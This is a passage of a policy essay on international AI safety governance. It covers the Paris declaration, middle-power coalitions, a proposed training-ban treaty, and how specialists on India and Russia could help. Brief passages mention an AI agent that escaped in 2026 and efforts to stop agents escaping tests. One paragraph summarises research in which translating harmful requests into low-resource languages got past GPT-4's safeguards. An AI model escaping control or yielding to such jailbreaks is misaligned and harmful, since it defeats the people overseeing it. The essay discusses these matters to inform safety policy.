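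According to ABC Color, developers also promised to publish their models' capabilities and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments said they would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) gives the full list of signatories:

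| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Civil society and research groups | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

Five of the six states had already signed the September call, so France was the only new one. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but are not on the list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical cooperation but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments are also missing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

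The text that OpenAI and Anthropic signed is weaker than the September call, which demanded mandatory testing and an institution that could verify compliance. The signatories instead promise to facilitate independent evaluation and will study a mechanism for cooperation. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Libnanews notes that the French presidency's account mentions neither a timetable nor sanctions.

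CeSIA's criticism is fair. The promise of independent evaluation, as reported, leaves open who the evaluators must be and when they get access. Anthropic could keep that promise while letting American organisations test a model and leaving out Britain's institute, as it reportedly did with Mythos 5.1 in September. The public repository is more promising because it needs no new authority. If developers publish results in the same format, a government without its own testers can compare models, and missing results are easy to notice.

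### The G20 and Geneva

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting he would put AI at the forefront and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Unlike the September call, the G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia. It works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

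A useful precedent is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members agree on standards and review each other's progress, and national regulators apply the rules, but the board can't fine banks or give orders to governments. Burnham could propose a similar board for frontier AI, with a common incident format as its first task. Several governments and both leading American developers already say they want better incident reporting, so a common format would be much easier to agree on than inspections.

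The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley is in Geneva in June 2027. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive with a common safety agenda and clear red lines that no developer may cross. The Swiss hosts will have to choose between a demanding text and a long list of endorsers. India got American and Chinese signatures in February by leaving out obligations, while Norway and Finland kept their demands and got neither country's signature. If the hosts want both, they could offer a general declaration to everyone and a separate, stricter commitment to those willing to sign it.

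### Two ways to bind the developers

LaForge and Orr argue in a Project Syndicate article, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), that voluntary promises by companies are not enough. Under their proposal, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU countries would together make access to their markets conditional on testing before deployment and independent audits. They would also share laboratories and monitor incidents jointly. By the IMF's estimates for 2025, these economies produce about $34 trillion a year, somewhat more than the United States.

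Such a coalition could break apart quickly, because each member that drops out makes the conditions harder for the others to enforce. In an invented example, meeting the conditions costs a developer $500 million a year, and the developer earns $400 million a year in profit in the EU and $200 million in the other members. It complies, because leaving would cost it $600 million. If two members that together account for $120 million of the profit then make separate arrangements with Washington, the remaining markets are worth only $480 million, and the developer does better by leaving them.

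Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects collective action problems with a similar plan, in which middle powers would pool their purchasing power. It adds that the United States might offer individual countries deals to stop an alternative from emerging. The G7 has already discussed one such offer, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. A government seeking approval might hesitate to impose conditions on American developers.

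The other design starts with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition that other states could join. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, proposed it in a draft treaty published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took in 2022, and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify.

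Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen chips fit in a single cabinet, so inspectors could not find them by their electricity use and would need records tracing each chip from the factory onwards. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would therefore be important members of the coalition, though they would not lead it.

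| | Joint market-access conditions | Treaty led by the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | LaForge and Orr | Scher and colleagues |
| Who has to agree first | A group of large markets | The two superpowers |
| Main rule | Testing and audits before a model goes on sale | No training above a low limit |
| Main method of checking | Evaluators with access to models | Chip records and monitored data centres |
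| A dangerous model that never goes on sale | Escapes, unless the conditions cover the whole company | Covered |
| Main weakness | Members can make separate deals | Neither superpower has proposed it |

The treaty would address loss of control much more thoroughly because it applies before a dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist, and the planned US-Chinese exchange on testing methods falls far short of a ban on training. Market-access conditions could start with the EU alone and expand, but a company could still build any model and keep it in its own data centres. The conditions would be most effective if they covered how a company tests and uses its models internally, as Australia plans, and if members agreed in advance not to make separate deals.

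### Leicht's case against safety coalitions

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates mistakenly treat other countries as a way to change what happens in American laboratories, and that this no longer works. He wrote before the September call, but his criticism applies to it directly.

His first reason is that an American developer can turn to its own government whenever a foreign rule becomes burdensome, so he doubts that the EU will seriously enforce its strictest requirements. He thinks such rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, as with the EU's data-protection law. Officials could agree on technical requirements, companies adapted, and the rules were entrenched before anyone powerful objected. He thinks AI is now too prominent for that. He is equally sceptical of the UN, which he believes has no power over an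 issue if a major power opposes its involvement.

Leicht also thinks these attempts do harm. American opponents of regulation can describe safety as a European import, which makes it harder to pass safety laws in the United States. In other countries, advocates ask governments to use their scarce influence over Washington for the whole world's benefit, and lose credibility when national interests come first. He credits Conjecture and ControlAI, two safety organisations, with being honest about what real pressure would take. They proposed that middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He considers that impossible to ask of an ally, and thinks any member of such a group would gain a lot by leaving it.

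*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that middle powers instead focus on adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, and argues that they can compete, and even lead, in doing so. Dean Ball has worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. Leicht's reasons are partly about safety. Criminals may use AI against rich countries whose defences are weak. If AI companies take over work that people now do, the United States can tax the profits and redistribute them, but a country that hosts none of these companies can't. Uneven access to AI could also restart old conflicts, or lead a desperate government to cut off chip supplies.

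He is right that these problems are neglected, and most of his proposals would be useful even if safety coalitions succeeded. But the proposals do little about loss of control. Better cyber defences would help against an escaped agent of the kind seen in 2026, but they would probably not be enough against a much more capable system, and a country that had adopted AI widely would have more machines for it to attack.

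### Bengio's answer and the evidence since September

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, sees safety and national interest as compatible. At a meeting in Ottawa in June, he said that Canada could lose a lot if others used AI unsafely, maliciously, or to dominate the country economically. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that other participants wanted AI companies to answer to an authority separate from the United States and China.

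One policy adviser at the meeting agreed with Leicht's premise, saying that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause. The adviser concluded that Canada needed a coalition because it lacked influence alone. Another participant had heard from employees of American laboratories who wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they did not trust their own government. This account is second-hand and the number of employees is unknown, but the public warnings from laboratory staff in September make it more believable.

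Bengio also supports building models outside the two superpowers. According to Paris Peace Forum (2025), he co-wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce frontier models and needs to do so to protect its members' sovereignty and security. Another co-author is from CeSIA. Leicht's complaint that safety advocates have been reluctant to support such projects, for fear of adding a competitor to the race, therefore does not apply to all of them. The fear is reasonable, and a joint laboratory would need to accept the tests that its members demand of others.

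Events since September support Leicht's view of Washington. The United States signed neither the call nor the Paris declaration, and ten days after the Paris meeting Trump promised in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" regulation. The US Treasury secretary's participation did not change that. American agencies have begun to seek early access to models and incident reports for themselves, but because of American security concerns rather than requests from other countries.

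Leicht's claim that safety work distracts governments from their own interests looks weaker, since governments seem able to pursue both. Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both the September call and the American declaration on AI supply chains in San Francisco. France and the Netherlands signed the Paris declaration in November, and three weeks later Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought together eight European companies to speed up AI development, according to the Greek site Enikos. Leicht's point about safety organisations, which have limited staff and money, may still be right.

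Nobody has yet tested his most important prediction, that foreign rules will collapse once they seriously burden an American developer. Australia announced safety conditions for frontier companies on 10 November, and the United States still welcomed it as a partner in San Francisco five days later, but the conditions are not yet law. The European Commission has so far only asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions, which take little effort to answer. If the Commission orders a change that delays a major release, the company will have a reason to ask Washington for help, and the other signatories will have to decide whether to support the EU.

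## What specialists in emerging powers contribute

A coalition that sets conditions for selling frontier models would need large markets such as India and Brazil as well as the EU, and its organisers would have to judge what those governments might accept. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on working on large global problems, thinks too few people can make such judgements and wants more specialists who know both an emerging power and a catastrophic risk. The idea is sensible, but two episodes from the 1990s suggest that technical experts matter at least as much as people who know a country well.

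### The argument and its reservations

80,000 Hours' *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)* starts from the expectation that China, and to a lesser extent India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, will affect how the world handles its largest problems. Western governments and companies will have to coordinate with these countries, and will do so badly if they misunderstand them. Few people combine knowledge of one of these countries with knowledge of AI or pandemics, so one more could be very useful. A specialist should be fluent enough to write a newspaper article about biotechnology in the country's language, and also needs local contacts and a second skill such as research or policy work.

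Governments can understand each other perfectly and still fail to cooperate because they want different things. Russia's reasons for opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons, for example, have been clear for years. A specialist can help most where both sides would accept an agreement but don't realise it.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has done little research on countries other than China. It labels *Specialist in emerging global powers*, its profile of careers focused on India and Russia, "under-researched" and "based on a shallow investigation". It also says that it knows only a few people who have seriously tried to build this expertise, and that it isn't sure what success looks like.

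Its India and Russia profile predicts that Russia will become increasingly important, but its longer article gives reasons to doubt this: Russia has a weaker technology industry than China, a much smaller economy and population, and slower growth. These doubts are justified for frontier AI but less relevant to nuclear war, where Russia's arsenal and warning systems matter far more than its software companies.

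The Indian government publishes its laws and most of its technology policy in English, and many Indians speak English and can already explain the country to foreigners. Specialists on India are still useful because a foreigner can understand every word of a ministry's statement and misjudge how far it commits the ministry.

Specialists also face personal risks. In January 2026 the British and American governments advised against all travel to Russia. Time spent in Russia or China, possibly even a single visit, could also disqualify a person from some Western government jobs, possibly including foreign ministry jobs where that experience would be useful. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* leaves specialists in India and Russia off its list of priority careers, but describes both fields as "under-explored" and potentially a very good fit for some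 people.

### How a specialist could help

Specialists help partly by reading documents in the original language. The Russian word *bezopasnost* means both "safety" and "security". When the news agency Prime reported in November 2026 that the leaders of Russia, China and the United States had agreed on the *bezopasnost* of AI use, the word could have meant preventing accidents, protecting against enemies, or both, but a translator into English has to choose. Russia's AI law of July 2026 requires state-supported models to respect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A presidential decree of November 2022 lists those values one by one. Translation software translates the phrase correctly, but a reader who doesn't know about the list could mistake the phrase for a slogan.

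Mistakes in translating English terms can discredit a proposal before anyone considers it. 80,000 Hours found that one possible Chinese translation of "existential risk" closely resembled the name of a computer game. An early Chinese translation of "effective altruism", the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to, sounded foreign and rather like a political ideology.

Specialists can also tell *settled policy from rhetoric*. After Vladimir Putin speaks at a conference, the Kremlin often publishes a list of instructions that names the responsible officials and sets deadlines. His order to develop AI with China appeared in such a list on 1 January 2025, a few weeks after the AI Journey conference. A specialist would look for a similar list before treating his November 2026 proposal for a new AI strategy as a decision. In India, the signs of settled policy are a notice in the official gazette, a budget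 and a named director. In September, Shinde (2026) wrote in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* that the government had established an AI safety institute. Two months later, Mint described efforts to make it operational. Asking who ran the institute and what it had spent would have shown whether it was operating.

A *track-two dialogue* brings together experts who have no official standing. Since they can't commit their governments, they can discuss a proposal without either side having to defend or reject it in public. If it looks workable, they report back to officials, who may use it in real negotiations. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War did this at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how such contacts helped persuade Soviet officials to accept limits on missile defence.

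The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known attempt to do the same for AI. In Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Most participants have come from China and the West, and neither India nor Russia has a comparable series. An organiser starting one there would need to know which professors have access to ministers and how to recognise a polite refusal.

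Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts about this kind of informal diplomacy for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at Geneva's Graduate Institute. They treat it as preparation for binding rules, not a substitute. Respondents thought cooperation would be easiest on training, incident reports and a common list of risks, because nobody would have to reveal sensitive details or share computing power. They most trusted academics and civil society, who had little power over the outcome, and least trusted companies, although companies know the most about the models. The regional cases were Latin America and the African Union, so the findings may not apply to India and are even less certain for Russia, where private contacts with foreigners can lead to prosecution.

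*Local safety research* can find dangers that testers in California or London would miss. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University found that GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of a set of harmful requests in English. When they translated each request into several languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, at least one translation worked for 79% of the requests. Newer models have better safeguards, but the exercise that Singapore led in 2025 still found weaker protection in some languages. It tested ten languages, including Telugu, which more than 80 million Indians speak, although India was not a founding member of the network that ran it.

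Local researchers could also staff a future regulator. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, an Indian company that tests AI systems, told Shinde that India needs an independent body with the power to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. His company might gain business from such a body, but he is right that it would need people who can do the testing.

### Where the expertise is

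India has several institutions that work on AI policy. Russia's best-known policy institutions concentrate on nuclear weapons and foreign policy, and much of the independent analysis of Russia now comes from abroad.

| Institution | Base | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie India | New Delhi | Research on AI policy; a technology summit held with India's foreign ministry |
| Observer Research Foundation | New Delhi | Studies of AI and nuclear policy; the Raisina Dialogue, also held with the foreign ministry |
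| Takshashila Institution | Bengaluru | Papers and courses on technology and geopolitics |
| Centre for Responsible AI, IIT Madras | Chennai | Technical research on fairness and on explaining AI decisions |
| PIR Center | Moscow | Training and publications on nuclear non-proliferation |
| IMEMO | Moscow | Research on arms control and the world economy |
| Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center | Berlin | Analysis by Russian and foreign specialists, many of whom left Moscow |
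| Center for Naval Analyses | Arlington, Virginia | Reports on Russian military AI, drawn largely from Russian-language sources |

Catastrophic risk from frontier models is at most a small part of what these institutions do. There is little published work, for instance, on what Russian engineers think about loss of control.

### The weapons laboratories after 1991

In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union ended, the directors of the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore flew to Sarov and Snezhinsk, the two closed cities where Russia designed its nuclear weapons. Both sides worried about what might happen to the Soviet stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Guards and scientists often went unpaid, and many sites had poor records of what they held. Some of the scientists already knew each other from 1988, when American and Soviet teams each measured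 a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

Official talks on securing Russia's nuclear material made slow progress, partly because Russia did not want American auditors inside its facilities. In 1994 the US Energy Department let its laboratories sign contracts directly with their Russian counterparts. By the end of that year they had installed modern fences and sensors at a building in Moscow's Kurchatov Institute that held enough uranium for a bomb. The work later spread to dozens of sites.

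The specialists affected how quickly the work started and how much access the Americans got. Russian scientists were more willing to accept visitors who understood their work than to accept auditors. But few of these visitors were experts on Russia. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos and later collected the participants' accounts in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), was a metallurgist. The episode is therefore better evidence for the value of technical exchanges than for that of language or area studies.

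It is also hard to say how many thefts the programme prevented. Police recovered kilograms of stolen weapons-usable uranium in the early 1990s, and reports of such cases later became rarer. Better fences and records probably helped, but Russia's economy also recovered and its security services regained control. Personal trust did not protect the programme from politics. Russia ended most joint work on securing nuclear material in late 2014 and suspended a wider nuclear research agreement in 2016.

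For AI, the closest equivalent would be engineers from rival developers sharing ways to stop an agent from escaping a test. Ebner and colleagues also recommend that companies send people who build models to such meetings, not only policy staff. Conditions are less favourable than in 1992, when the Russian laboratories belonged to the state and badly needed the American money. AI developers compete for customers and are well funded.

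### Strobe Talbott and Jaswant Singh

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and the CIA learned of the first tests from public reports. Indian engineers had hidden their preparations from American satellites, but the Bharatiya Janata Party, which had just come to power, had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". An official review led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that American analysts had expected Indian leaders to reason much as American ones would. The analysts, whose job was to know India, had treated the promise as rhetoric. Jeremiah recommended consulting more outside experts.

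The United States imposed sanctions on India and then began to negotiate. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, met Jaswant Singh 14 times in seven countries between June 1998 and September 2000. Singh became India's foreign minister during the talks. Talbott wanted India to sign the treaty that bans nuclear tests, stop making material for bombs, limit its missiles and tighten its export controls. Singh wanted an end to sanctions and acceptance of India as a nuclear power.

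India has still not signed the treaty and did not stop making bomb material. It kept to the moratorium on tests it had announced before the talks began, and strengthened its export law in 2005. Talbott wrote in *Engaging India* (2004) that Singh had come closer to achieving his aims than he had. But relations between India and the United States improved. Bill Clinton visited India in March 2000, the first American president to do so in 22 years, and five years later the two governments began to negotiate a deal on civilian nuclear power.

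Talbott specialized in the Soviet Union, not India, and had translated Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs as a young man. His team included people who knew South Asia and nuclear policy, among them Bruce Riedel and Robert Einhorn. They probably helped him see that India would accept some restraints voluntarily but would not give up its nuclear option by treaty. This insight was useful, but India still did not sign the test-ban treaty, and the US Senate weakened Talbott's position by rejecting the treaty in 1999. American interest in India as a counterweight to China would probably have improved relations anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

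The same distinction may help with frontier AI. India might agree to test models at home, or to report incidents to other governments, well before it joined a treaty with inspections.

### How well experts forecast

The best-known evidence against relying on specialists comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. From the 1980s until 2003 he collected more than 82,000 probability estimates from them on questions inside and outside their fields. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

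Tetlock scored the estimates in two ways. *Calibration* measures whether events to which a person gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* measures whether the person gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Someone who gives every event a one-in-three chance can be well calibrated, but their estimates don't show which events are more likely.

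Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that about 15% of the events experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists were no more accurate than experts from other fields who answered the same questions, though both groups did better than students who had read only a short briefing. The best forecasters accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the best statistical models accounted for nearly half. People who explained everything with one big idea were the least accurate, especially in long-range forecasts about their own subject.

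This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a Russia specialist can predict whether Putin will sign an AI agreement. It matters less to negotiators, who also need to know what a sentence commits the other side to, which official can approve a change, and what wording that official could defend at home. Tetlock did not test this knowledge. The outsiders in his study were well informed and could read what specialists had written, so their success does not show that a government could manage without specialists.

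The reply has limits, because a negotiator who drafts a compromise is also predicting that the other side will accept it. If specialists are overconfident about elections and wars, they may also be overconfident about what other governments will accept. Governments could check this by having specialists and well-informed outsiders write down how likely they think acceptance is before each meeting, then scoring those estimates afterwards.

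### Two readings of India's statements

Two statements from India show what knowledge of a country adds. On 21 September 2026, unnamed IT ministry sources said India had no reason to pause its research. On 23 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said AI's risks now called for a law.

An outsider who knew only these two statements would probably conclude that India had dismissed the danger, changed its mind within five weeks and would soon have a law. People in India can make the same mistake. NDTV's *India Needs Sector-Specific AI Rules, Not Omnibus Law* begins by saying that India "will soon have a dedicated law", but according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, Vaishnaw had promised only a consultation paper and did not say when a bill might reach Parliament.

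A specialist would have followed the earlier statements. Vaishnaw said in June that he thought India needed a new law, according to ETV Bharat's *AI World Vastly Different From IT Act Era* (2026). The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the ministry's senior civil servant, said something similar in July. He added that his officials could prepare a draft, but he could not say when a law would follow.

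| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Vaishnaw | India needs a new law for AI |
| 3 July | Krishnan | The time has probably come for separate legislation |
| 17 September | Vaishnaw | New technology always needs some regulation |
| 21 September | Unnamed ministry sources | India has no reason to pause its research |
| 8 October | Vaishnaw | A consultation paper will appear within a month |
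| 23 October | Vaishnaw | AI's risks have crossed a threshold and need a law |

The September statement fits this sequence because the sources were discussing research, not regulation. They spoke anonymously to a news agency, according to Business Standard, so their answer did not commit anyone to anything. They also said they were concerned about safety.

A specialist would also expect the law to be light and slow to arrive. In October Vaishnaw criticised what he called the European habit of trying to "swat" innovation early, and said his government had always leaned towards innovation. Aryan reports in *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* that Vaishnaw expected industry to do most of the regulating. India's record suggests a long wait. The government appointed a committee on data protection in 2017, Parliament passed the act in 2023, and the detailed rules followed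 in November 2025. In 2023 ministers also promised a Digital India Act to replace the information technology law of 2000, but the old law is still in force.

Vaishnaw's reference to nuclear power as a model for AI rules also needs background. He spoke of countries that sat together and agreed on principles, so he probably had in mind something closer to the Convention on Nuclear Safety than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, which an outsider might think of first. India has ratified the convention, under which countries follow common principles for power stations and review each other's reports, but has always refused to join the treaty. The convention would be a much weaker model than the inspection agency that Norway's prime minister has proposed.

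Specialists are prone to seeing continuity everywhere. Someone who has watched Indian ministers promise laws for years may dismiss "crossed a threshold" as conference rhetoric, just as the CIA's analysts dismissed the manifesto in 1998. But some of what officials said that autumn was new. On 8 October, according to Hindustan Times, Krishnan said that the existential risks of AI had become far more explicit. In November, NDTV Profit reported that the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. A specialist who was sure that India would regulate only how AI is used might have missed both signs.

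The *Brier score* is a simple way to compare the two readers' forecasts. It squares the difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose that on 8 October the outsider gave an 80% chance that the consultation paper would appear within a month, and the specialist gave 30%. The paper did not appear, so the outsider scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the specialist 0.3² = 0.09. But someone who knew nothing about India, but knew that governments often miss deadlines, might also have said 30%. It would take dozens of such questions to show that knowledge of India made the difference.

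### Fewer people, and more obstacles

The United States has paid for the study of foreign languages and regions since 1958, when the launch of Sputnik alarmed Congress. 80,000 Hours suggests one such scheme, the Foreign Language and Area Studies Fellowships, to American students who want to specialise in India or Russia. In September 2025 the US Education Department cancelled the last year of a four-year round of these grants. That year the Trump administration also dismantled the Wilson Center, the Washington institute that housed the Kennan Institute for Russian studies. The Kennan Institute has continued independently.

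Enrollment in Russian courses at American colleges fell from more than 44,000 in 1990 to fewer than 18,000 in 2021, according to the Modern Language Association. Hindi courses have never had more than a few thousand students. Machine translation may discourage more people from starting a language, although it helps least with the legal and political background that makes a text hard to understand.

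Western researchers have found it difficult to work in Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Russian government closed Carnegie's Moscow office that April. In 2024 it declared both Carnegie and the Institute of International Education, which helps run the American Fulbright exchanges, "undesirable", so Russians who work with them risk prosecution. A Western graduate who starts now may have to study Russian in Kazakhstan or Armenia and interview Russians who have left. These emigrants know a lot about Russia, but their knowledge of its ministries becomes more outdated every year, and few support the government.

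India is much easier to visit, but the government restricts foreign money for research and charities. In January 2024 it cancelled the foreign-funding licence of the Centre for Policy Research, one of the country's leading think tanks. A foreign foundation that wanted to support AI safety research in India would need to choose its partners carefully.

Citizens of these countries could do much of the work better than Western specialists. They already know the language and institutions, and they can take jobs closed to foreigners. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, saying that the career best suits people from the country concerned and that foreigners struggle to get jobs at Chinese think tanks and perhaps at those elsewhere.

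This is already happening in India. In CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*, Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India and Ravi Venkatesan of the Institute for Human Flourishing explain in English why India answered the September calls for a slowdown as it did. A diplomat who read it would understand the ministry's answer without years of studying India.

Local specialists have their own constraints. Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation need the foreign ministry's goodwill for their largest conferences, which gives them access to officials but also a reason to criticise gently. This makes Carnegie India's favourable verdict on the New Delhi summit less convincing. Specialists in Russia face greater danger. Since 2022, Russians have faced up to eight years in prison for "confidential cooperation" with a foreign state or organisation against Russia's security, and courts have convicted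 hypersonics physicists of treason. A Russian engineer who told foreigners about a dangerous AI test could face similar charges.

Western governments therefore still need some specialists of their own, particularly on Russia. For India, paying researchers in Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai to test models would probably be more useful than training more foreigners to interpret the ministry's statements.
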